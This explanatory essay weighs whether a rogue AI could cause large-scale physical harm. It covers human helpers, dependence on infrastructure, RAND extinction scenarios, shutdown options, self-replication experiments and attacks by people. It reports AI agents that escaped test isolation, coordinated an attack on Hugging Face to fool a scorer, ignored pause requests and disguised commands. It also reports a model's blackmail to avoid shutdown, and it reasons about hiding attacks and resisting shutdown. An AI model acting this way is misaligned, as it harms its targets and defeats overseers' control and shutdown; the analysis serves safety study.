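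Some people do apply for work that looks dishonest, however. On RentAHuman, a request for help with one-time login codes, which protect accounts from intruders, attracted 79 applications, and an offer of $150 for each verified financial account attracted 35. Mehta and Deshkumar classed both as abuse. But applying is easier than doing the job, and fraud is far less serious than cutting off a city's water.

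### Splitting the work into harmless parts

The usual reply to the problem of witnesses is that helpers don't have to know the purpose of their tasks. One person could photograph a site, another collect a package and another deliver it. Criminal lawyers use the term "innocent agent" for someone who unknowingly carries out part of another's crime. Krook argues that AI agents could hire such people through ordinary job platforms. He also proposes making hired workers liable for some obvious risks, which would give them a reason to ask more questions.

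Some evidence suggests that the first part of this works. On RentAHuman, workers see only the description of their own task, and the site labelled 300 of the 303 tasks as posted by a human. In seven of them, an automated system asked people to phone a public library and sent their answers back to a computer. The callers had no way of knowing what the answers were for. Human planners have gone much further. The two women who smeared nerve agent on Kim Jong-nam's face in 2017 said they thought they were filming a prank, but the planners had met and rehearsed with them in person.

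Screening is unlikely to catch well-disguised parts of a harmful plan. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging tasks that move the conversation to another messaging service. Together the rules flagged 51 tasks that the researchers considered abusive and only one harmless task. But they wrote the rules after labelling those same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The rules also check for signs of fraud, which an errand with an innocent description wouldn't have.

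A divided project has more ways to fail, though, as the journalist with the missing flyers discovered. If a plan has 20 parts with one worker each, and each worker independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing the job properly and a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, there is about a 12 per cent chance that every part is done properly and a 33 per cent chance that at least one worker reports it. The AI could hire spare workers for every part, but each of them might also report the job.

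| Workers hired for each part | Every part gets done | Nobody reports | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 per cent | 67 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Two | 82 per cent | 45 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Three | 98 per cent | 30 per cent | 29 per cent |

With these invented numbers, adding spare workers raises the chance of success at first and then lowers it. If splitting the job cleverly cut the chance that each worker reports it to 0.2 per cent, three workers per part would succeed 87 per cent of the time. The main disagreement is over whether that is achievable, and there is very little evidence either way. The people the AISI agent targeted were suspicious, but they were dealing with code, and the RentAHuman tasks weren't parts of a larger attack as far as anyone knows.

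Splitting up the work suits some kinds of harm much better than others. A courier could leave a small transmitter near a crane without knowing what it was, and the first premise would then fail for that crane. But reaching a thousand cranes would take about a thousand deliveries, and the early victims would warn the rest unless all the attacks came at once. By contrast, the shared flaw in Yarbo's mowers exposed about eleven thousand machines without any deliveries.

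## What the AI itself needs from people

Huge numbers of people already do work that keeps AI systems running, such as operating power stations, making chips and mending cables. Rogue software might have to pay or trick a courier, but it wouldn't have to persuade these people to do their jobs. The fifth premise of the argument for limits is that an AI system can't do without them, so it can't do so much harm that they stop working.

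### Electricity, cooling, chips and repairs

Large AI models run in data centres on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, says a GPU lasts about 5 to 7 years, and the table uses that figure for chips. The other times in the table are rough estimates of how long each supply would last if everybody stopped work at once.

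| What a data centre needs | Who supplies it | How long it would last without them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power-station and grid operators, fuel suppliers, line crews | Hours to weeks, then a day or two on diesel generators |
| Cooling | Technicians who look after pumps, chillers and water | Weeks or months, but only minutes if the pumps lose power |
| Repairs | Technicians on site and makers of spare parts | Capacity shrinks slowly |
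| Replacement chips | Miners, chemical firms, toolmakers, chip-factory engineers | 5 to 7 years |
| Network links | Crews who mend cables on land and at sea | Months to years, with worse connections as cables break |

The power supply would fail long before the chips wore out. Coal and gas power stations need fuel deliveries, and a grid with no operators would probably collapse at the first serious fault. GPUs fail much more gradually. Meta reported in 2024 that faults interrupted a training run on 16,384 GPUs 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. It said software restarted the run almost every time with little human help. Faulty GPUs or memory caused 220 of these interruptions. If each of the 220 meant one dead GPU, about 9 per cent would fail in a year, and more than half would still work after five years without repairs.

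A small amount of electricity is fairly easy to produce without people. A server with eight GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts. In a sunny place, solar panels covering a tennis court could supply that, with the equivalent of two electric-car batteries for the night. A model small enough for one server might run like this for years, until a fan or a power converter broke, but it could not make new chips or run in large numbers. An AI would therefore depend on people almost completely to grow, but less so to keep running for a while.

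### The argument from dependence

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, suggested that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would then probably be doomed too. An AI that killed the people who run the grid and make GPUs would lose the electricity and new hardware it needs to keep running.

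Chips are the hardest part to replace. Only a few companies can do each step of making the most advanced ones, and the steps take place in different parts of the world. Engineers also learn much of the work from one another, and other organisations have found this knowledge hard to copy. Cotra and Lee debate how soon AI systems could manage without such people in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan have tacit knowledge that they haven't written down, such as which settings keep one particular machine from going wrong.

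AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work all this out for itself, but says it would have to test its skills first or risk its future on untested ones. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still couldn't run a chip factory. The tests would also be easy to see, because it is much easier to tell whether an AI is running its own power grid than whether it is hiding its aims. An AI could instead force or persuade the skilled workers to carry on until it had learned their jobs, but AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult because there are so many of them in so many countries.

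Companies want to automate chip factories and power stations to save or earn money, so an AI could practise running them openly, at their owners' request. People would see the tests but regard them as progress, so visibility is less of an obstacle to the AI than it seems. A reader of the AI Impacts post also complained that it overstates the AI's difficulties by overlooking obvious partial solutions. One is stockpiling GPUs, which could give the AI several years before it needed new ones. But the GPUs would be useless without power, and a working grid can't be stockpiled.

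If AI Impacts is right, an AI with long-term plans has a good reason not to harm people while it still needs them. The argument doesn't show that it would remain harmless once it could do without them.

### RAND's four requirements

RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by asking what an AI would need to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

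Vermeer's team expected some people to survive even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, because humans are so numerous and widely spread. The team considered disease a more plausible threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The third possibility was secretly producing a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide, which could eventually make the whole planet uninhabitable. Vermeer calls extinction very hard to bring about but not completely impossible.

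The team concluded that an AI would need all of the following to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The last item restates the fifth premise as a condition. An AI would need to outlast society because it would still have to kill the survivors after the collapse. The four items partly overlap, since an AI that was very good at persuading people might gain control of chemical plants through the people who run them.

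Critics replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. An AI with much greater abilities might find a method the team hadn't thought of, and it could take control without killing many people. They gave the example of Rotterdam, where German bombing killed about 1,150 people in May 1940. The Netherlands then surrendered, although the bombing had killed only about 0.01 per cent of its roughly nine million people. Once an AI was in control, the critics said, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

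The Dutch example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a German army was already in the country. The bombing of Britain over the following year killed about 43,000 civilians, roughly seven times as large a share of the population as in the Dutch case, and Britain did not surrender. But the critics are right that the argument from dependence has a gap. If people surrendered, the AI could order them to keep the power stations and chip factories running. Its need for people would then give it a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, which offers them little reassurance.

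Only extinction would involve all four requirements. An AI would need control of enough pumps to cut off a region's water, but it could do so by mistake, without intending harm, persuading anyone or being able to survive without people.

### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. If a plague killed everybody, they would keep the power plants running, repair what broke, and mine quartz and turn it into new chips. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

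Lee and Cotra mostly agree about how intelligent AI will be. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI systems were intelligent enough for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he doubts they would have the bodies for it. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to something fragile, and he thinks today's humanoid robots are far behind. Cotra suspects that the robots' main problem is their control software, though she says robotics researchers disagree about this. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without better hands.

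The next disagreement is over how quickly robots could multiply. Cotra puts current production of humanoids at thousands or tens of thousands. Suppose that makers build 10,000 this year and double production every year:

robots built in year *n* = 10,000 × 2^n

If robot production doubled every year, it would reach about 10 million a year after ten years, with about 20 million robots made in total. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, so there would be roughly enough robots only towards the end of her ten years, and only if one robot could replace one person. If production tripled every year instead, it would reach about 590 million a year by then. Robots could therefore make her forecast come true, but only if very fast growth started almost immediately.

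Lee's main reason for expecting a longer wait is repair. A robot that works for a week and then needs a new elbow motor may be an impressive prototype, but it can't replace a worker who lasts for decades. The number of robots that factories would have to build or repair each year is

robots built or repaired per year = robots at work / working life in years

| Working life between factory visits | Robots built or repaired each year to keep 20 million at work |
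|---|---|
| One week | About 1 billion |
| One year | 20 million |
| Ten years | 2 million |

If robots broke down after a week of work, a large share of them would be busy repairing the others. Lee agrees that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could tolerate weekly breakdowns. He also cites his reporting on Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches at about 4 miles per hour. Six years ago the robots already seemed to work well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance and thin profits held them back. This is only one company, but it suggests that a machine may spread slowly even after it works well.

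Cotra has two replies to Lee's example of chip factories left without their engineers' tacit knowledge. Companies could train AI systems on the Taiwanese engineers' work before anyone disappeared, because automating scarce work would be profitable. A sufficiently intelligent AI might also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepts that more chip factories would be very profitable, but doubts that robots would remove the real obstacle. He expects most routine factory work to be automated already, leaving unusual faults that somebody has to know how to fix. Cotra's first reply seems stronger, because trial and error in a chip factory is slow and wastes expensive materials, while training could happen when the experts were still there to correct mistakes.

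The two also discuss a halfway stage, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Someone would have to be at the mine in Chile when a machine jams, and others would have to climb telephone poles or pull fibre through crawl spaces. Even if robots did 99 per cent of each job, people would still be needed across the world to do the remaining 1 per cent.

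Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do nearly all the physical work, with only thousands of people helping. The number of people an AI needs matters more for safety than the date it becomes completely self-sufficient. An AI that needs tens of millions of people has to keep a whole society going, while one that needs a few thousand could perhaps rely on people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Once it was openly in power, it would no longer need to hide them. Nobody has counted how many people AI needs today, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track the number over time.

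Cotra also thinks a superintelligent system might manage without humanoid robots, by directing laboratory research towards tiny self-copying machines, partly biological, that would make most of today's industry unnecessary. She doesn't think anyone can confidently call this very unlikely. Lee doesn't rule it out either, but thinks it might take decades. This route has no track record, so most of the evidence that could settle their disagreement in the next few years will come from robots. Lee will watch how many humanoids companies make and how much they cost to buy and repair. Cotra would also count specialised machines that take over parts of the work, while Lee expects such machines to leave an essential 1 to 5 per cent of it to people.

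### An AI that doesn't care, or doesn't know

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI needs its own robots only if it wants to rule a world without people. It could kill everyone and itself without robots, so its dependence on people restrains it only if it wants to survive.

AI Impacts concedes part of this. Its argument is about an AI with long-term goals, and it mentions that some humans kill others and then themselves. It adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. That is true of a deliberate takeover, but an agent trying to finish a task tonight doesn't need next year's chips, and it could still do a lot of damage while working on the task. The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 were pursuing short tasks of this kind.

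An AI could cause harm by mistake even if it had every reason to avoid it. If it didn't know that a pump supplied a power station's cooling water, its need for electricity wouldn't stop it from switching off the pump. It could also overestimate its own skills and discover that it couldn't run a grid alone only after the operators were gone.

An AI that depends on people could also do a great deal of harm short of causing collapse. Puerto Rico's long blackout after Hurricane Maria did not threaten power to data centres elsewhere. An AI that understood its needs might carefully protect Taiwan's chip factories but not a city that made nothing it used. The fifth premise therefore rules out very little large-scale harm.

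Depending on people can give an AI a motive to harm them. The people who supply its electricity can also cut it off, so an AI that is trying to keep running has a reason to deceive or threaten them. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the fictional executive was at risk because he planned to shut the model down.

### Turning it off

If a rogue AI ran in only one data centre, staff could shut it down by opening the circuit breakers. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that companies already run models like Claude and ChatGPT across several data centres, and that a rogue system might copy itself to more. But experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving a model of hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious, and that the largest models need too much hardware to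 spread like an ordinary computer worm.

Hardware is the stronger of the two barriers. Sending 500 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes only about 67 minutes, but few of the machines that could receive the model could run it. An AI could rent suitable machines with stolen money if it got past the provider's identity checks. UK AISI tested five leading models from early 2025 on 86 tasks involved in self-copying. The tasks they struggled with included passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. Those models are many generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

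*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world.

| Option | Intended effect | Main doubt | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses destroy electronics or cut off their power | Buildings shield much of the equipment | Widespread blackouts and a risk of nuclear war |
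| Internet shutdown | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate | Traffic finds other routes | Disruption of banks, emergency services and industrial controls |
| Software that fights the AI | It deletes the AI or uses up its computing power | Nobody has shown that it would work | It might escape control as well |

At full strength, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy many small electronic parts. But a windowless, metal-clad building would reduce the field inside to a tenth, and data centres may be well shielded. One explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, which other nuclear powers might mistake for the start of an attack. The pulse would be more likely to damage the power grid, which would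 hurt people at least as much as the AI. At 10 deaths per million people per day, roughly the rate in recent long outages, a two-week nationwide blackout would kill about 46,000 people even if supplies kept arriving from outside.

An internet shutdown would be less destructive but hard to complete. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers at the top of the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day. People would lose most of the web, but an AI could use the numbers directly. Governments could also disconnect the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, along with important groups of undersea cables. This would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some. Copies of the AI that were already running would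 also survive, and people would have to find them without using the internet.

Vermeer thinks that software designed to fight the AI might work better, though he calls the idea highly speculative. One version would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needed, and another would search for the AI and delete it. The second program could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But the second program might lose if its makers restricted it enough to keep it under control.

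The conclusion that none of these options is reliable applies to an AI that is unusually hard to stop, because Vermeer assumes that it can already survive without human maintainers and so the fifth premise no longer holds. He also leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he says would probably work better where people could identify the targets. People would therefore have a much better chance of stopping an AI that still needed large data centres than his three options suggest, provided they acted before it could survive without them.

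They would also have to identify the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which finding out who was responsible emerged as a key need. Ordinary faults can look like an attack, as they did to the Homeland Security Secretary's contact in November 2026, and shutting down the internet because of a faulty router would do far more damage than the fault itself.

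### Copies on television boxes

Large data centres are the easiest places to switch an AI off, so a small model that didn't need them would be harder to stop. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether such a model could spread through cheap household devices. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* describes three tests by the researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman:

- They linked 15 Android TV boxes, costing about 5,000 rupees (roughly $55) each. Together the boxes ran a model with 26 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model, but very slowly.
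- They gave a model with 9 billion parameters nine kinds of hardware, from small circuit boards to desktop computers. It got an AI model running on eight of them.
- They put models in a simulated network of eight computers. One called GLM-5.2 copied itself to all eight in four attempts out of five, and to seven in the other. The other models failed almost every time.

No single system did all of this. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence, but only in simplified tests with some security steps removed. These models were presumably much too large to run on a few TV boxes, and models small enough to do so couldn't yet spread reliably. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself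 across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* makes clear that Anthropic also did not show a fully autonomous system spreading between real household devices.

The researchers projected that small models could copy themselves without help by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They expected small models that carried their own parameters to follow soon afterwards. These would be harder to shut down. A program that relies on a model hosted elsewhere stops working when the host cuts it off, but no single host can shut down copies that carry the whole model with them. The projection is a rough extrapolation from simplified tests, so it could easily be too early.

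Anthropic expects such copies to double in number over days rather than minutes, which would give defenders some time. With the earlier Mirai malware, which took over cameras and home routers, owners and internet providers cleared 92 per cent of infections in 14 days when the providers quarantined infected customers. Without notifying customers, the figure was 74 per cent. Those rates correspond to infections halving every 3.8 days and every 7.2 days. If new copies appear at a steady rate too, then

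net doublings per day = 1 / doubling time − 1 / halving time

Suppose the AI doubles every five days when nobody interferes. Without notices to customers, it would still double about every 16 days. With quarantine, it would halve about every 17 days and eventually die out. Fairly ordinary work by internet providers could therefore determine whether such a slow AI spreads or disappears. Stopping a real one might be harder, because restarting a device usually removes Mirai, but an AI that saved itself to the device's storage would come back. Owners would also have to fix the weakness that let it in, often a default password.

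An AI like this would still need people. Householders would pay for its electricity and internet connection, and replace its hardware when a TV box broke. But they wouldn't know they were doing so, and no single person could withdraw more than one box. At 15 boxes per copy, a million infected boxes could run about 67,000 copies, all very slowly. Under the fifth premise, people can use an AI's dependence against it, but that works much better when the AI depends on one power company than when it depends on a million television owners.

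Copies on television boxes would not by themselves control anything heavy. Giuseppe Serio of Upstream, a company that sells security for connected vehicles, says in the Tom's Guide article *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* that nobody has demonstrated such a worm on fleets of vehicles or robots. He adds that separate controllers often handle steering and braking, so a worm in the main computer wouldn't automatically control them. His company would benefit from more alarm about vehicles, which makes his caution more believable. But he also warns that a worm could do harm without taking control. If it used up the computing power a robot needs to detect obstacles, the robot might detect a person in its path too late.

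## Comparison with rogue human actors

According to the argument for limits, a rogue AI would do no more harm than rogue human actors already do. That could be true without being reassuring, because those actors include governments with armies as well as individuals with trucks.

### Which humans to compare with

The deadliest attacks by one person in recent decades have killed up to about 200 people each. An organised group can divide the work, prepare for years and strike several places on the same day, and the deadliest such attack killed nearly 3,000 people.

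States have done far worse. In June 1938 Chinese soldiers broke the dykes of the Yellow River to stop the Japanese army, and historians' estimates of the deaths from flooding, hunger and disease run to several hundred thousand. If the comparison includes wars as well as state sabotage such as Stuxnet, humans already do almost any harm short of extinction, so the conclusion would be true but no longer describe a limit.

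Attacks by people with help from AI are a newer baseline, with few cases. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a rented Tesla pickup outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the blast, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but he served in the special forces, so his training probably mattered more than the chatbot. The attacker in the Monterrey intrusion got much more help from AI but did not gain access to any pumps.

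A lone person is the natural comparison for one hijacked machine, and an organised group for many AI agents working together. States are a useful comparison mainly for skill and resources, since a state can spend years studying an industrial plant.

### Six attacks by people

The death tolls in the table leave out the attackers.

| Attack | Deaths | Cost at the time | Preparation | What ended it |
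|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, 2016: one man drove a 19-tonne truck into a crowd | 86 | No agreed total | Rented the truck days before | Police shot him after about five minutes |
| Germanwings, 2015: a co-pilot crashed his airliner | 149 | $300 million set aside by insurers | Web searches in the days before and a rehearsal on the previous flight | The aircraft hit a mountain |
| Maroochy, 2000: a former contractor released sewage | None | A$13,111 in clean-up costs that he had to repay | Had worked for the firm that installed the controls | Police stopped his car |
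| Metcalf, 2013: gunfire on a substation | None | More than $15 million | Unknown, but the attackers first cut communication cables | The gunmen left |
| Moore County, 2022: gunfire on two substations | 1 | No agreed total | Unknown | The gunmen left, and crews restored power in about four days |
| 11 September 2001: 19 men hijacked four airliners | 2,977 | More than $30 billion in insured losses | More than two years | Three aircraft hit buildings, and passengers fought back on the fourth |

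The number of attackers is a poor guide to the number of deaths. In May 2016, Islamic State sent a team of suicide bombers to attack a gas plant at Taji, near Baghdad. They killed at least 14 people and set three gas storage units on fire, but firefighters put out the fire. Two months later, one man in Nice killed about six times as many people by driving a truck along a promenade packed for a national holiday.

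The same kind of vehicle can also do much less harm. In 2024 a man crashed a stolen articulated truck into a government office in Brenham, Texas, and killed two people. The driver in Granby and the drivers of the stolen tanks killed no bystanders. Those incidents are a reasonable guide to the damage heavy machines do to buildings, but the Nice attack shows how much harm a machine can do in a few minutes when somebody aims it at people.

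An attack on a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016 might have been as bad as the one in Nice if the truck's automatic emergency brakes hadn't stopped it. The attack killed 12 people, including the truck's original driver, whom the attacker had shot earlier. The attacker could steer and accelerate but apparently didn't override the emergency braking. Rogue software that had taken over the truck's computers might be able to switch off the emergency braking, unless a separate controller handled the brakes.

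The Moore County shooting cut power to up to 40,000 customers, or about 100,000 people at 2.5 per customer. Several longer outages killed 10 people per million per day. At that rate, four days without power would kill about four people in Moore County. The one known death is consistent with that estimate, since many customers got their power back sooner and some blackout deaths go unnoticed.

On 11 September 2001 the fourth attack failed because the passengers had learnt about the others. The first aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8.46. Passengers on the fourth heard about it by telephone and attacked the hijackers, and the aircraft crashed in a field at 10.03, 77 minutes after the first impact. If all four aircraft had reached their targets in the same minute, nobody on board could have learnt of the other attacks in time to act.

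### What people have that software lacks

Because a person has a body, they can use nearly any machine, including an old bulldozer that software can't control. This makes small attacks easy and so more frequent. It adds little to the worst-case harm, because a person can only be in one place at a time and the harm depends on what is nearby.

Local access can let an attacker keep other people from intervening. On Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015, the captain left the cockpit, and the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door behind him and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain could not get back in because airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors against hijackers after September 2001. Lubitz needed hardly any physical effort, since the autopilot flew the aircraft into the mountain, but he did need to be a trusted crew member inside the locked cockpit. If an intruder had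 been able to send the same command over a network, the two pilots could have switched the autopilot off.

Vitek Boden, who attacked the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, had local access and tacit skill. He had worked for the firm that put radio controls on the council's sewage pumping stations, about 140 of them. After he left the firm, the council turned down his job application. Between February and April 2000 he drove around the district with a laptop and a radio and sent false commands at least 46 times. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, creeks and the grounds of a hotel, killing fish and other wildlife but no people.

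Engineers first looked for ordinary faults. One then noticed that the false messages carried the identification number of a pumping station that was working properly. He gave the station a new number, so any later message with the old number had to be false. Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April and found the equipment, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison.

Boden had nearly every advantage an attacker could want, yet the harm he did was far from large-scale, which supports the argument for limits. But he was one man sending commands to one system, and he had to be within radio range. Many pumps today have controllers on the internet, as the Minnesota attacks showed, so an intruder often doesn't need to be nearby. Local access therefore matters less for attacks on small waterworks than it did in 2000, though it still matters for cockpits and for switches that someone has to turn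 by hand.

Tacit skill mainly raises the worst case, since wrecking a plant takes far more knowledge than stopping it.

Human attackers also have the advantage of being able to work offline. Heemeyer armoured his bulldozer for about a year and a half in a shed, where no monitoring software could detect the work. The September 2001 hijackers met in person and kept most of the plan out of writing. AI agents usually plan on computers that belong to somebody else, and current models write down much of their reasoning. A large attack needs long preparation, and an AI system would have more trouble than a careful person keeping that preparation secret if anyone read the system's logs.

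### Seven hundred agents against one company

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and nobody read the logs in time. The attack is the best evidence so far of what AI agents can do in large numbers. The target was purely digital, and the agents took data and credentials without moving any machinery or hurting anyone.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but on 8 July some that were stuck on the unsolved tasks found a way to leave messages in an internal store of software packages that they could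 all reach.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes what followed. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Other agents passed its assignments down to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originally came from it.

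METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got it. The version OpenAI was using made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Hugging Face at first got the motive wrong. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions.

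METR's explanation is the better one, because its researchers could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only their actions. It has weaknesses too. The researchers left much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts an agent had disguised a command it ran.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the attack with the help of a language model, which sorted its security data. Several signals together exposed the intrusion, which had spread through internal systems over a weekend. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki in November that the security team saw many attempts at once, some clumsy. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui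 torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that these attempts soon showed the team that it was not an ordinary human attack.

OpenAI took longer. According to Axios (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, it had missed several warning signs in the weeks before. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, to ask whether its own data was safe. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, Hugging Face had already done so.

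The attack on Hugging Face had wound down by then, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they ended. Other agents went on breaking into OpenAI's own network until 19 July, when the company began to stop the runs. It could do that because it was running the test on its own computers.

Al-Qaeda needed more than two years to prepare 19 men. The message board went from one agent to about 700 attackers in under three days. At the 2 per cent chance of reporting assumed earlier for human helpers, the chance that 700 of them would all keep quiet would be less than one in a million:

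0.98^700 ≈ 0.0000007

That calculation assumes that the helpers decide independently. But agents that run on the same model tend to react alike, so either most of them go along or most of them refuse. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised but still treated the solution as its goal. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, was struck by how readily agents risked failing their own task to learn something useful for the group. Human organisations usually need pay, ideology or fear to get that kind of loyalty.

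The agents had some advantages over a human group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them with similar abilities and problems, and gave some far more computing than its customers get. They didn't have to recruit strangers or find money. But they interfered with one another, and at least one group ignored requests to pause. Rogue software outside a laboratory would first need to obtain computers to run hundreds of large models.

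None of this shows that 700 agents could wreck a power station. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. *Infosecurity Magazine's You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* argues that the agents chose Hugging Face as a shortcut to something else. They would have the same reason to break into a water utility only if it had something they wanted, and most utilities have little that would help with a hacking test. But an agent that did break in might stop a pump by accident.

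### What software has that people lack

The most important difference between a rogue AI and human attackers is that the AI can copy itself. In the earlier example, attacking 700 different plants took about 1.4 million hours, nearly all of it spent learning the designs. Seven hundred agents working in parallel without breaks could do that in 2,001 hours each, or 83 days. At the $63 an hour that Forescout paid to adapt its exploit, this would cost about $88 million. The estimate assumes that an agent can learn a plant as well as a human engineer can, which no test has shown. If it can, copying would weaken the protection that unique designs give plants, even if each agent learnt no faster than a person. A state could hire 700 engineers for the same job, but it would have trouble stopping them from talking about it.

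Copies of an AI agent add less to an attack on mass-produced equipment, because an ordinary program can already repeat the same attack everywhere. The NotPetya malware, for example, spread around the world in 2017 without any AI.

Speed makes the worst case worse only when an attack happens faster than people can respond. The passengers on the fourth aircraft had just enough time to respond, but an attack that stopped a thousand pumps in one minute would leave no time for a warning. Once the pumps stopped, how quickly harm followed would depend on physical processes. A water tower takes about a day to empty however quickly its pump stopped, which gives operators a day to act. When people have time to react, speed only lets an attacker make more attempts.

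A rogue AI that runs continuously can always be watching for an exposed controller or a forgotten password, so it will find more openings in a year than a person, who has to sleep. It can also attack again soon after a repair, until the operators disconnect the plant. It can keep this up only while someone is paying for its computing, whether or not they know it.

Fear of arrest doesn't seem to have restrained the worst human attackers. The attackers died in the three deadliest cases in the table, and Lubitz and the September 2001 hijackers had planned to. An AI system without that fear therefore has no advantage over them, though it does over the much larger number of people who could do harm but don't want to go to prison, so the main effect is on how often attacks happen. An AI system with a state's skill but without the fear of retaliation that may hold states back could also make the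 worst attacks more harmful.

| Trait | Who has it | What it raises |
|---|---|---|
| A body | People | Only the frequency |
| Local access | People | The worst case |
| Tacit skill | People | The worst case |
| Working offline | People | The worst case |
| Copies | AI agents | The worst case, if many sites are open to attack at once |
| Speed | AI agents | The worst case if nobody can respond in time, otherwise only the frequency |
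| Constant attention | AI agents | Only the frequency, if operators can disconnect |
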